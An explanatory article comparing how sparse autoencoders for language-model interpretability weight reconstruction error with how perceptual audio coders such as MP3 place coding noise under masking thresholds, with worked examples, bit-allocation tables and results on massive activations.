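# Weighting activation reconstruction error by downstream sensitivity

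## Activations, their approximations and the error left over

Interpretability research tries to work out what a neural network computes by examining the numbers inside it as well as its inputs and outputs. In a language model, those numbers form long vectors, many for every word of text, which nobody can read directly. Researchers often replace each vector with a simpler description, a short list of components from a fixed catalogue, and study that instead. The description is never exact, and researchers disagree about how to measure what it loses. The choice of measure matters because a method trained to reduce one kind of loss will let other kinds grow.

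### From layer to layer

A transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It represents each token as a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which computes new vectors from the ones it receives. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (Laus, Verdun and colleagues, 2026) describes the two steps inside a layer. Self-attention first mixes the vectors across the sequence, and this is the only step in which one token can affect another. A nonlinear map then transforms each token's vector separately.

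Each step adds its result to the vector already there. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) calls the running total the residual stream and describes it as the bottleneck through which earlier layers pass information to all later ones. An activation is the vector that the network computes at one layer for one token. In Pythia-410M, a small open model with 24 layers, a residual-stream activation has 1,024 coordinates.

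The individual coordinates of an activation rarely mean much. Lieberum and colleagues point to several lines of evidence that a significant fraction of a language model's activations are sparse linear combinations, meaning sums of a few directions from a very large set, where each direction corresponds to a meaningful feature of the text. If that is right, the useful description of an activation is a list of the directions present and their strengths. The directions are not labelled in the network, so researchers have to find them.

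### The sparse autoencoder

The usual tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. It has two halves. In the version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, take as their baseline, the encoder turns an activation x into a list of strengths z, and the decoder turns z back into an approximation x̂:

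z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The columns of W_dec are the dictionary's directions. A latent is a dictionary entry together with the strength at which it is active on a given token. Latents far outnumber the activation's coordinates. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations taken five sixths of the way through the network.

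Training adjusts the matrices to make this quantity small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared length of the reconstruction error, the difference between the activation and its approximation. Its average over tokens is the mean squared error (MSE), which counts every direction equally. For example, reconstructing an activation of (3, 4) as either (3, 3) or (2, 4) gives a squared error of 1. The second term, the L1 penalty, adds up the strengths of the active latents, and λ sets how heavily that sum counts relative to the reconstruction error. The penalty pushes most strengths to zero, as intended, but Gao and colleagues note that it also shrinks the strengths that remain.

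Their alternative, TopK, drops the penalty, so the loss is just the squared error. The encoder keeps the k largest strengths on each token and sets the rest to zero. Lieberum and colleagues used a third rule for Gemma Scope, a public collection of more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. Each latent has a learned threshold and outputs zero below it, and the penalty depends on the number of active latents, not their strengths. All of these rules keep the squared error in the loss, and it is still the usual choice. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a reconstruction loss plus a sparsity term, as the early work did.

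### Measuring what is lost

L0 is the average number of latents active per token. A TopK SAE with 16,384 latents and k = 32 has an L0 of 32, so it uses about one in 500 of its latents to describe each token.

Explained variance is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction captures. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists it, along with MSE, as the most natural way to measure reconstruction. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), a personal research log, reports a squared error of 161.3 per token against a total variance of 4,131.1 for one SAE in the middle of Pythia-410M. The explained variance is therefore 1 − 161.3/4,131.1, or 96.1 percent.

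Both measures cover only the error in the activation. To see how that error affects the network, researchers use a method called splicing. They run the network up to the chosen layer, replace the true activation with the reconstruction, and run the rest of the network on it. Splicing after the thirteenth layer of Pythia-410M leaves eleven layers that run on the reconstruction.

One of the two measures of the damage from splicing is the loss increase. The network's loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and the loss increase is the average rise in this loss over a large body of text. Suppose the network gives three candidate next tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 before splicing, and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 after. If the text continues with the first candidate, the loss rises by ln(0.7/0.6), or about 0.15. If it continues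 with the second, the loss falls by about 0.41, and splicing seems to have improved the network on that token.

The output KL (Kullback-Leibler divergence) does not depend on which token came next. It averages the change in loss over every candidate token, weighted by the original probabilities. Here that gives 0.7 × 0.154 − 0.2 × 0.405, or about 0.027. The KL is positive unless the two sets of predictions agree exactly, so an improvement on one token cannot fully cancel a worsening on another.

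An SAE can explain most of the variance in activations and still raise the network's loss substantially when spliced in. The Pythia SAE that explained 96.1 percent of the variance raised the loss by about 76.5 percent, with a wide interval of about 62 to 95 percent. Because of that uncertainty, and because the SAE kept only eight latents per token and had little training, the result is weak evidence of how a good SAE would perform. In the log, training a 32-latent SAE for the same layer on ten times as much data reduced its loss increase from 28.6 percent to 8.0 percent.

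The reason explained variance overstated the quality of the reconstruction should apply more widely, though. In that layer, almost all the variance lies along a single direction out of 1,024. An SAE that reconstructs this direction well scores highly regardless of how it reconstructs the others. Averaged over tokens, the error vector was 57.6 percent as long as its activation, which is hard to reconcile with a nearly perfect reconstruction.

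Measures taken at the output can also mislead. Many papers report the percentage of loss recovered, where 0 percent is the loss after setting the activation to zero and 100 percent is the original model's loss. The 16-million-latent SAE for GPT-4 scored 98.2 percent on this scale. Gao and colleagues regard the score as uninformative, because zeroing the residual stream damages the network so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well. They preferred to estimate how much training compute a language model would need to match the loss of GPT-4 with the SAE spliced in, which was 10 percent of the compute used to train GPT-4.

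### Where the error falls

An SAE could remove the error by using enough active latents, but a description with a thousand active latents is no easier to read than the original activation. Gao and colleagues observe that reconstruction becomes trivial when k, the number of active latents, approaches the number of coordinates in the activation.

At small k, some error remains even as the dictionary grows. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts the MSE of their GPT-4 SAEs from the number of latents and k. They expressed MSE as a fraction of the error from always predicting the average activation. The formula fit much better when it included a term that remains however large the dictionary gets. This term is about 0.20 at k = 32 and about 0.18 at k = 128. They suggest that the activations may contain some unstructured noise, or structure that SAEs do not capture.

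This floor is extrapolated from a curve and cannot hold for every SAE. The same paper points out that an infinitely wide SAE with a single active latent could reconstruct every possible activation perfectly by keeping a separate entry for each, but it would explain nothing. Any dictionary that people can train and read leaves some error.

At a fixed L0, "error must fall somewhere in activation space" (Deshpande, 2026, *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*), and the loss function determines where.

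Two reconstructions can have the same sparsity and squared error but put the error in different coordinates. For example, two tokens might have activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a dictionary that has one latent for each coordinate. Reconstruction A returns (1.5, 0) and (0, 1), so its error is in the first coordinate. Reconstruction B returns (1, 0) and (0, 1.5), so its error is in the second. Both have an L0 of 1 and a total squared error of 0.25, and the standard training loss favours neither.

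Suppose that the later layers use the first coordinate and ignore the second. Splicing in B then leaves the network's predictions unchanged, while splicing in A changes them. Suppose also that a researcher wants to recover some property of the text from the second coordinate with a linear readout, which is a linear predictor fitted to activations, whether or not the network uses the property. A does not harm this readout, but B does. Deshpande uses a two-dimensional case of this kind to prove that MSE and L0 together do not determine which linear readouts still work on the approximated activations.

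Trained SAEs with the same MSE can also differ in how much they raise the model's loss. In experiments on GPT-2 small with L0 held at 128, Gao and colleagues found that TopK SAEs raised the loss less than SAEs with other sparsity rules at the same MSE. Since the total error was the same, the TopK errors must have been of a kind that harmed the predictions less. Lieberum and colleagues found a similar difference between places in the network. SAEs on the residual stream left about the same share of variance unexplained as SAEs on the outputs of single attention or MLP layers, but they consistently raised the loss more. They conjecture that a single layer contributes only a small part of the residual stream, so even a large relative error in its output is a small relative error in what later layers receive.

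None of this makes MSE useless as a guide. When Gao and colleagues kept the sparsity fixed and varied only the size of the dictionary, MSE and output KL followed each other along a clean curve. The open question is what to do when they part, and there are three main answers:

- Plain squared error: count an error the same in every direction, whatever the later layers or anyone else might do with it.
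- Weighting by effect on the output: count an error by how far it changes the network's predictions, either by splicing during training or by means of a sensitivity matrix that estimates the change in advance.
- Protecting what a separate reader could decode: keep error out of the directions from which a linear readout could recover something of interest, even if the network never uses them.

In the two-coordinate case, A and B are equally good under the first answer, B is better under the second, and A is better under the third if the second coordinate holds the property of interest. This disagreement matters in practice because the hoped-for applications Lieberum and colleagues list include correcting hallucinations and preventing deception by autonomous AI agents. A tool for preventing deception might need information that has no visible effect on the next token.

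### The comparison with audio coding

MP3 and similar audio coders face the same kind of choice. A coder with few bits available must distort the sound, and MP3 hides the distortion by placing it near louder sounds of similar pitch, which mask it. *Psychoacoustic Calibration of Loss Functions for Efficient End-to-End Neural Audio Coding* (2021) explains that the coder computes a threshold of audibility and tolerates error below it. The second of the three answers applies this rule with the later layers of the network as the listener. The third answer is an objection to that choice of listener, because an SAE's reconstruction has to serve both the rest of the network and the person trying to understand it, whereas MP3 audio only has to sound right to people.

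In *Just Noticeable Difference for Deep Machine Vision*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) studied how much an image can be distorted before the change affects a classifier's output. They reported that networks tolerated images with a signal-to-noise ratio of only 9.56 decibels, which corresponds to a typical error of roughly 85 out of 255 brightness levels per pixel. *Perceptual Video Coding for Machines via Satisfied Machine Ratio Modeling* (2022) objected that this result was based on four dated networks and a single task.

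Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Just Noticeable Difference Modeling for Deep Visual Features*, applied the idea to the activations inside vision networks instead of images. They trained an estimator to predict how much each part of an activation can be disturbed before the network's output gets worse. Disturbances shaped by its predictions did less harm than random noise of equal strength. The work of Laus and colleagues is closest to the present case because it deals with language models. They compress the vectors stored for self-attention to use as information about earlier tokens. They describe perceptual coding as the closest method to theirs "in spirit", with attention serving as the perceptual model.

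All of these works aim to save memory or bandwidth. The nearest precedent in interpretability is *Interpretability as Compression* (2024), which treats an SAE as a way to transmit activations within some tolerance. The tolerance can apply to either the reconstruction error or the change in the network's loss. In the Pythia log, an SAE is likewise called a "learned lossy codec", and sensitivity-weighted error is listed as a next step. No interpretability paper seems to make the parallel with perceptual audio coding explicit. The parallel is an explanatory comparison, not an established method, and only experiments can show whether a network's later layers resemble a listener closely enough for the MP3 rule to work on them.

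## How perceptual audio coders decide where error may go

MP3 and similar coders rely on masking, a limit of hearing that researchers have measured since the 1930s. The masking threshold is the level below which a louder sound hides a quieter one. A perceptual coder estimates this threshold from the music many times a second.

### Masking and how far it reaches

Researchers measure sound levels in decibels (dB), a logarithmic scale on which each increase of 10 dB means ten times the power. The threshold in quiet is the minimum level at which a tone is audible in silence. It varies with frequency and is lowest near 4 kHz, where it is around 0 dB. Coder designers cannot know how loud a listener will set the volume, so they usually assume the smallest signal in the recording will play at about this lowest threshold (Painter and Spanias, 2000, *Perceptual Coding of Digital Audio*). This is safe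 at quiet to moderate volumes, but a listener who turns the volume up may hear error that the designers counted as inaudible.

Masking is strongest between sounds of similar frequency because of how the inner ear separates them. Sound sends waves along a membrane in the cochlea, and each place on the membrane responds most strongly to one frequency. The ear therefore works like a row of overlapping filters, and the range that one filter passes is a critical band. To measure a critical band's width, experimenters play a narrow band of noise between two tones and find the level at which listeners first notice the noise. This level stays constant while the tones are within a critical band of each other, then drops quickly as they move further apart. Critical bands are about 100 Hz wide at frequencies up to 500 Hz, and about a fifth of their centre frequency above that. Twenty-five critical bands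 cover the range of hearing. The width of one band is a unit of distance in frequency called the Bark.

How much a sound hides depends on whether it is more like a tone or noise. In one experiment that Painter and Spanias describe, a band of noise at 80 dB around 410 Hz hid a 410 Hz tone as loud as 76 dB, which is 4 dB below the noise. In another, a 1 kHz tone at 80 dB hid noise around the same frequency only up to 56 dB, or 24 dB below the tone. The 20 dB difference between these gaps is a factor of 100 in power. Coding error usually resembles noise, so a tone such as a pure flute note hides it poorly.

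Masking also spreads into neighbouring bands, further upwards in frequency than downwards. A common approximation lowers the threshold by 10 dB for each Bark above the masking sound and by 25 dB for each Bark below it. The 1 kHz tone would then hide noise up to about 46 dB one band higher and 31 dB one band lower. Masking spreads further from louder sounds. In the coder described in *Co-Adaptive Entropy Modeling and Rate-Distortion-Optimal Bit Allocation for Perceptual Audio Coding* (2026), the threshold falls by 27 dB per Bark above a 40 dB sound, but by only about 12 dB per Bark above an 80 dB one.

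A loud sound also masks sounds that come shortly before or after it. Masking lasts 50 to 300 milliseconds after the loud sound stops, depending on how strong and how long it was, but starts only a millisecond or two before the sound begins. In one measurement, the masking threshold 2 milliseconds before the onset was 25 dB lower than during the sound.

### From speech coders to MP3

Early digital speech coders minimized the squared difference between the original and coded signals. This produces noise with a flat spectrum, as strong at frequencies where the voice is nearly silent as at frequencies where it is loud (Herre, Quackenbush and colleagues, 2025, *Perceptual Audio Coding*). Atal and Schroeder (1979), in *Predictive coding of speech signals and subjective error criteria*, objected that listeners do not judge distortion by its root-mean-square size alone. The theory of masking suggested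 that people would hear little or none of the noise near the formants, the resonances where a voice is loudest.

Schroeder gave an example of how little a numerical improvement can mean in *Speech and Hearing*, a 1983 talk. He recalled designing a filter that improved the speech-to-noise ratio of a recording by more than 20 dB. The speech sounded less noisy, but listeners understood no more of it than before.

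Schroeder then worked with Atal and J. L. Hall of AT&T Bell Laboratories to build a model of hearing into the coder's design. They published the method in *Optimizing Digital Speech Coders by Exploiting Masking Properties of the Human Ear* (1979). It converts the spectra of the speech and the noise to the Bark scale and spreads each of them as the inner ear would. It then computes how loud the noise will sound while the speech is playing, and shapes the noise to minimize that loudness. According to Schroeder, listeners could hardly tell the coded speech from the original, even when the coder used only one bit per sample for the part of the signal it could not predict.

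Speech coders save many bits by using a model of the vocal tract, but Jayant, Johnston and Safranek (1993) point out in *Signal Compression Based on Models of Human Perception* that no single model covers all the sources of audio. Music coders therefore have to get more of their savings from a model of the listener. Johnston (1988) built a music coder around such a model in *Transform Coding of Audio Signals Using Perceptual Noise Criteria*.

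MP3 is the third of three audio formats in the later MPEG-1 standard. Painter and Spanias write that many MP3 encoders use a listener model closely related to Johnston's. According to Herre and colleagues, MP3 stereo typically sounds good or transparent (listeners cannot tell it from the original) at 128 to 192 kilobits per second. A CD uses about 1,410 kilobits per second, seven to eleven times as many.

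### From a frame of sound to a bit allocation

Johnston's coder cuts the sound into slightly overlapping frames of 2,048 samples, or 64 milliseconds at his sampling rate. A Fourier transform splits each frame into 1,024 frequencies, and the coder adds up the power in each critical band.

The next step is to estimate the masking threshold. The coder spreads the power of each band into its neighbours, which gives a spread power C_i for band number i. It then measures how noise-like the frame is by dividing the geometric mean of its power spectrum by the arithmetic mean. This ratio is one for a perfectly flat spectrum and approaches zero when a few frequencies hold most of the power. Johnston converts it to a number α, which runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a pure tone, and sets the threshold in decibels at

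T_i = 10 log₁₀ C_i − [α(14.5 + i) + (1 − α) × 5.5]

For a tone in the ninth band, around 1 kHz, the threshold is 23.5 dB below the signal, close to the 24 dB in the experiment with a 1 kHz tone. For noise, it is 5.5 dB below the signal in every band. The coder then corrects for the power that the spreading added, and uses the threshold in quiet wherever the result is lower than it.

One of the two listener models in the MPEG-1 standard builds the threshold from individual sounds. It classifies a peak in the spectrum as a tone if it exceeds its surroundings by at least 7 dB, and it pools the remaining power in each band as noise. It computes the threshold that each tone and each band of noise would produce alone, then adds these to the threshold in quiet. Painter and Spanias applied this model to a frame of pop music. The error had to be more than 20 dB below the signal at some frequencies,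 but less than 3 dB below it was enough at others. Some high frequencies needed no bits at all, because other sounds masked them completely.

The constants in these models are not settled. *Automatic Minimisation of Masking in Multitrack Audio using Subgroups* (2018) gives the MPEG standard's values as 6 dB for noise and 29 dB for tones, the same in every band. Johnston's value for tones rises from 15.5 dB in the lowest band to almost 40 dB in the highest.

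With a threshold for each band, the coder can work out where it needs to spend bits. The signal-to-mask ratio (SMR) is the level of the signal minus the masking threshold, and the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the level of the signal minus the level of the coding error. *Neural Speech and Audio Coding* (2024) describes how MPEG coders use the difference between them, the noise-to-mask ratio:

NMR = SMR − SNR = noise level − masking threshold

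If the model is right, error with an NMR below zero is inaudible.

The error comes from quantization, which rounds the strength of each frequency to the nearest of a limited set of values. Each extra bit doubles the number of values, which halves both the spacing between them and the rounding error. The error's power therefore falls to a quarter, a drop of about 6 dB. The MPEG procedure gives bits to the band with the largest noise-to-mask ratio (NMR), recomputes the NMRs, and repeats.

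When there are too few bits to bring every NMR below zero, some error will be audible. Johnston's coder multiplies all the thresholds by the same factor until the frame fits the available bits, so the error exceeds the mask by the same amount in every band. The 2026 coder also keeps unused bits in reserve. The decoder only restores the rounded values to their original scale and converts them to sound, so it needs no model of hearing.

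### Ten bits across three bands

Suppose a frame contains a band of noise near 350 Hz and tones near 1 kHz and 2.5 kHz, all too far apart to mask one another. The coder has ten bits to divide among three values, one from each band, and each bit given to a value lowers its quantization noise by 6 dB. The thresholds in the table come from Johnston's formula.

| | Noise, 350 Hz | Tone, 1 kHz | Tone, 2.5 kHz |
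|---|---|---|---|
| Signal level | 70 dB | 58 dB | 52 dB |
| Masking threshold | 64.5 dB | 34.5 dB | 22.5 dB |
| SMR | 5.5 dB | 23.5 dB | 29.5 dB |
| **Least squared error:** bits | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Noise level | 40 dB | 40 dB | 40 dB |
| NMR | −24.5 dB | +5.5 dB | +17.5 dB |
| **Noise under the mask:** bits | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Noise level | 64 dB | 34 dB | 22 dB |
| NMR | −0.5 dB | −0.5 dB | −0.5 dB |

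To minimize squared error, the coder gives each bit to the band with the most noise, until the noise in all three bands is 40 dB. In the two bands with tones, this noise is above the masking threshold, so a listener hears it. In the 350 Hz band, the noise is 24.5 dB lower than it needs to be, which wastes four bits.

To keep the noise under the mask, the coder gives each bit to the band with the largest NMR. The 2.5 kHz tone is the quietest of the three sounds, but it gets the first bit and half of the total. After ten bits, the noise in every band is just below the threshold.

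The second allocation produces about 84 times as much squared error as the first. The first explains 99.7 percent of the signal's variance, and the second explains 76.7 percent. The second still sounds better if the thresholds are right. Herre and colleagues describe the loss of signal-to-noise ratio as an intentional side effect of perceptual coding, because the ear does not respond to it.

Nearly all of the extra error is in the 350 Hz band, where the coder relies on noise masking other noise. Johnston's 5.5 dB, however, comes from measurements of noise masking a tone. Painter and Spanias say that noise masking noise is harder to characterize, and they cite a study that implies a gap of nearly 26 dB. If that figure applied here, the coding noise in the 350 Hz band would be about 20 dB above the mask, and the second allocation might sound worse than the first because its weights would be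 inaccurate.

A masking threshold can also guide the training of a neural audio coder. *Psychoacoustic Calibration of Loss Functions for Efficient End-to-End Neural Audio Coding* uses a training loss that gives more weight to error in frequency bands where masking is weak, and adds a term that pushes the error below the threshold. This is the closest audio counterpart to a sensitivity-weighted loss for an SAE.

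Johnston also used the threshold to estimate the fewest bits that would keep all the error inaudible, which he called perceptual entropy. Across his test recordings it never exceeded 2.23 bits per sample, compared with 16 for a CD. Rock music and unaccompanied singing needed the most bits, more than piano and flute, which engineers considered hard to code. Veldhuis (1992), in *Bit Rates in Audio Source Coding*, computed similar lower bounds by combining masking models with rate-distortion theory, the mathematics of how many bits are needed to keep error to a given level.

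### Testing the model of the listener

Blind listening tests are the most direct check on a masking model. Johnston coded 14 music recordings, ranging from baroque harpsichord to hard rock, at four bits per sample. In a double-blind test, 43 people listened on headphones to pairs of two-second excerpts, one original and one coded, and tried to pick the original. They were right 47 percent of the time, about the same as guessing.

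A result like that could also mean that the test was too insensitive to detect anything. To check this, Johnston added random noise, 60 dB below the music, to a pipe organ recording in four of the trials. Listeners picked the clean version in 87 percent of those trials. The noise was faint, but it covered all frequencies, probably including many where the organ provided little masking.

The test is good evidence that the coder was transparent at four bits per sample, but weaker evidence that the computed threshold was accurate. The coder's estimates put the need at no more than about 3.1 bits per sample for any recording, so at four bits the error should have stayed below the threshold rather than at it. Johnston acknowledged that four bits was more than the coder needed and reported that three seemed to be enough in informal listening.

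Listening tests for small impairments in sound now have a standard procedure, ITU-R Recommendation BS.1116. These tests need many listeners, so engineers also use software. Perceptual evaluation of audio quality (PEAQ) uses a model of hearing to compare a coded recording with the original and score the difference. *Uniform Convergence Bounds for Codec Selection* (2018) uses PEAQ as the measure of error when choosing between audio coders, and notes that a more accurate measure could replace it. PEAQ makes it practical to compare many coders, but it relies on the same kind of psychoacoustic knowledge as the coders do. If both leave out some feature of hearing, only a listening test will reveal the problem.

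Pre-echo is a well-known example of what a masking model can miss. When the decoder turns rounded frequencies back into sound, the rounding error spreads over the whole frame. If a 64-millisecond frame starts in silence and ends with a drum stroke, the noise that the drum would mask also fills the silence before it. Backward masking lasts only a millisecond or two, so the listener hears a burst of noise before the drum. Coders reduce pre-echo by using shorter frames around sudden sounds, but shorter frames separate frequencies less precisely. *Achieving high quality speech at low bit rates* (Atal, 1995) makes the broader point that the masking models of the time were valid only for fairly steady sound.

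Johnston's threshold uses only the power at each frequency and ignores phase, the relative timing of the frequencies. Schroeder described an experiment in which Sönke Mehrgardt masked a 1,200 Hz tone with two sounds that had the same power spectrum but different phases. One had random phases, while the other had aligned phases, so its energy arrived in sharp pulses with gaps between them. At low pitches, the masking thresholds differed by as much as 40 dB. Schroeder suggested that listeners could hear the tone in the gaps. A coder that used only the power spectrum would compute the same threshold for both sounds.

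Thresholds also vary between people, so error that most people can't hear may be obvious to a trained listener. Painter and Spanias report that the amount of backward masking in experiments depends significantly on the subjects' training. Johnston recruited mainly people with listening experience or an interest in sound, because musicians, recording engineers and audio enthusiasts had given more consistent judgements in pilot studies.

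Repeated encoding causes a different problem, because each coding adds its own error. In the three-band example, the noise in each band is 0.5 dB below the mask, so a single coding is inaudible. If a broadcaster decodes the file and codes it again in the same way, this adds a second error of the same size. When the two errors are independent, the total noise power doubles, which raises the noise by 3 dB, to 2.5 dB above the mask.

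### A second listener

A masking threshold is a guide to what people will hear, but computer programs also analyze many recordings. Whether perceptual coding harms that analysis depends on which parts of the signal the program uses. In the three-band example, masking-based coding would be worse for a program that measured small variations in the 350 Hz noise, because the SNR there is 6 dB, compared with 30 dB after squared-error coding. It would be better for a program that measured the 2.5 kHz tone, where the SNR is 30 dB instead of 12 dB.

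*Impact of Audio Data Compression on Feature Extraction for Vocal Biomarker Detection* compares voice features measured from uncompressed and compressed recordings. The features come from an earlier project to detect type 2 diabetes from the voice. They include pitch, intensity and jitter, a measure of small irregularities in pitch from one vibration of the vocal folds to the next. Breathy, hoarse and rough voices typically have high jitter.

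Compression seems to affect some voice measurements more than others. *On Acoustic Voice Quality Index measurement reliability in digital health applications*, a review of an index that clinicians use to assess voice disorders, cites evidence that MP3 compression has little effect on fundamental frequency, the physical basis of pitch. The review warns that two components of the index, which draw on a wider range of frequencies, may be less robust. One measures how clearly the voice's regular vibration stands out, and the other uses the average spectrum over a whole recording. The review did not examine this further because few of the studies it covered had stored recordings as MP3s.

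Biologists often have little choice but to use compressed recordings. *Disentangling the Evolutionary Cause–Effect Relationships of Environment, Sexual Selection, and Body Size With Birdsong Frequency* combined MP3s from Xeno-canto, a large public archive of bird recordings, with uncompressed recordings from another archive. It relied on earlier work by Araya-Salas and colleagues, who found that MP3 compression did not, on average, shift acoustic measurements in a consistent direction, and that measurements from compressed and uncompressed files agreed well. Compression did make measurements of extreme frequencies less precise, especially when the bit rate was variable. A loss of precision matters less when researchers average over many songs than when they identify a single call.

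Compression has also had a fairly small effect on automated classification. *How index selection, compression, and recording schedule impact the description of ecological soundscapes* tested whether a classifier could use five-minute recordings to distinguish primary forest, logged forest and cleared land. It did not test whether the classifier could recognize individual species. The heaviest compression reduced accuracy by 5.8 percent when the classifier used analytical indices, which are formulas that summarize a recording, and by 3 percent when it used the AudioSet Fingerprint, a set of features from a neural network trained on general audio.

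The drop in accuracy came from greater confusion between primary and logged forest, while cleared land remained easier to distinguish. The study suggests that high-pitched and quiet sounds, such as the calls of particular animals, may be important for telling the two kinds of forest apart, and compression alters these sounds the most. Cleared land may differ more in overall loudness, which compression largely preserves. The average loss in accuracy can therefore be small even when the loss is larger for distinctions that depend on what the coder removes.

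The comparison with uncompressed audio cannot show how much of this loss the masking model causes. A coder that minimized squared error at the same bit rate might hurt the classifier even more, since it would also tend to lose quiet sounds. Isolating the masking model's effect would require comparing MP3 with such a coder.

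## The case for plain squared error

An audio coder that minimizes squared error uses bits on sound that nobody will hear, but its designers don't have to model human hearing, so they can't model it wrongly. The same argument applies to an SAE trained on plain squared error, which requires no model of how the network's later layers respond to reconstruction errors. Those layers are less well understood than human hearing, so the risk of modelling them badly may be greater.

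### What squared error does not have to assume

Squared error can be computed from only the activation and its approximation. For a loss that takes account of later layers, the researcher also has to decide which output counts, for example the probabilities of the next token or the text the model writes afterwards, and which texts to measure it on. The choice of texts matters because a direction that has no effect on later layers in encyclopedia articles may have one in computer code.

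It also gives a guarantee that covers many uses at once. A linear readout multiplies the coordinates of an activation by a list of weights w and adds up the results. A reconstruction error e changes the readout by w·e, and

|w·e| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖e‖

A short error vector therefore limits the damage to every linear readout, including ones nobody has thought of yet. This bound is loose if the error is long, and in the Pythia-410M log the average error was more than half as long as the activation. The bound is also loose for a property that shows up only as a small variation in the activation, because a readout needs large weights to pick it up, and large weights amplify the error too.

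A small squared error also keeps the reconstruction near a vector that the network computed. A loss on the predictions alone would be low for any vector that led to the same predictions, even one that the later layers processed differently. Such a vector would be a poor description of the original activation.

Training on squared error also takes less compute than training on the spliced network's predictions, which would mean running the later layers at every step. Squared error needs only the activations, which can be stored in advance. The activations of Gemma 2 9B on eight billion tokens fill about 100 tebibytes of disk for a single place in the network, but Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at least ten times less than running the model once more to regenerate them. With the activations on disk, they could retrain SAEs at will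 and vary the sparsity separately from other settings.

Training is also easy to standardize. The typical length of an activation can differ by orders of magnitude between layers, so Lieberum and colleagues divided the activations from each place in the model by a single number that made their average squared length one. This made training settings carry over more reliably between layers.

Some evidence suggests that SAEs trained with plain squared error capture information that the loss doesn't explicitly target. Gao and colleagues assembled 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, on subjects such as sentiment and the language of a text, and looked for the single latent that best predicted each answer. For their GPT-4 SAEs, the average score improved throughout training, although the SAEs were not trained on the labels. The best latents also predicted the answers better than the best single coordinates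 of the residual stream. But the score is noisy, and it depends on the researchers' assumptions about which features a good SAE should contain.

### How closely it follows the network's predictions

The main empirical argument for squared error is that reducing it usually reduces the harm from splicing. Gao and colleagues found a clean power law between MSE and output KL at a fixed L0, and MSE has the same kind of relationship with loss increase. Cutting MSE by a given factor therefore always cuts the loss increase by a fixed factor, so a researcher who knows the curve can predict the loss increase from the MSE. Among SAEs that differ only in size, a separate measure of downstream harm would give the same ranking as MSE.

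A second experiment in the same paper comes closer to showing cause and effect. The researchers froze an SAE's dictionary and its choice of latents on each token, then adjusted only the latents' strengths to minimize squared error. The network's loss with the SAE spliced in fell noticeably, both for TopK SAEs and for SAEs with an L1 penalty, even though the adjustment did not use the network's predictions.

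The relationship between MSE and the network's loss weakens when something other than dictionary size changes. When Gao and colleagues let SAEs trained with k latents per token use more at test time, MSE became substantially worse well above k, but the effect on the network's loss was milder. By contrast, MSE understated the harm in the last two layers of GPT-2 small, where it improved while the harm from splicing in the SAE kept growing. Across layers, they found no clear relation between MSE and the increase in loss.

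Even where lower MSE means less harm, the remaining harm can be large. The GPT-4 SAE avoided 98.2 percent of the loss increase caused by zeroing the activations, yet using its reconstructions still raised the model's loss to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a modest rise in loss corresponds to a large cut in compute. If loss fell as the 0.05 power of compute, for example, a tenfold cut would raise it by only about 12 percent.

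Even so, the figure implies that the SAE lost about as much predictive ability as GPT-4 gained from the last tenfold increase in its training. Squared error might do better, because Gao and colleagues lacked the resources to train their largest SAE to convergence.

MSE misleads most clearly at the first token of a text. In most layers of GPT-2 small, the activation there is more than ten times as long as those at other positions. SAEs reconstruct it unusually well relative to its size, but splicing harms predictions there more than elsewhere. Gao and colleagues suggest that most of the activation's length serves attention at later tokens, which attend to the first token when little else is relevant. If so, the part that helps predict the second token would be a small share of the vector, and an SAE could reconstruct that part badly with little effect on the MSE.

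### When one direction holds nearly all the variance

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the effect of these very long activations across whole collections of text. Massive activations are extreme values in a few coordinates on a few tokens, often including the first. They can concentrate most of a layer's variance along one direction, the first principal component. In the middle layers of the models studied, this direction held between about 70 and 99.9 percent of the variance.

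As in the Pythia-410M log, explained variance then mostly reflects that one direction. To work out the size of the effect, split each reconstruction error into a part along the dominant direction and a part at right angles to it. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared lengths of the parts add up to the squared length of the whole. The activation's distance from the average splits in the same way. If p is the dominant direction's share of the variance, and U is the share of variance that the SAE leaves unexplained, then

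U_total = p × U_dominant + (1 − p) × U_other

The SAEs in the study reconstructed the dominant direction almost perfectly, and error along it made up less than 0.3 percent of the total. Dropping that term gives

U_other / U_total ≈ 1 / (1 − p)

In Qwen-2.5-7B, the dominant direction held 99.888 percent of the total variance (p), leaving 0.112 percent for all the other directions. The SAE left 33.0 percent of that remainder unexplained. This is only 0.037 percent of the total, so the SAE explained 99.96 percent of the variance overall. Measuring the error in the other directions against the total variance, rather than against their own variance, makes it look roughly 890 times smaller. An SAE that reproduced only the dominant direction would still have explained about 99.89 percent of the total.

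Delisle and Tan gave every SAE 64 active latents per token and a dictionary four times as large as the number of coordinates. The table shows the loss increase in nats per token (the unit for natural logarithms) for five of the nine models for which they reported this comparison.

| Model | Variance in dominant direction | Unexplained, all directions | Unexplained, other directions | Loss increase |
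|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.89% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 0.115 |
| GPT-2 | 96.85% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 0.081 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.74% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 0.089 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.50% | 1.28% | 28.4% | 0.238 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.29% | 6.67% | 21.7% | 0.080 |

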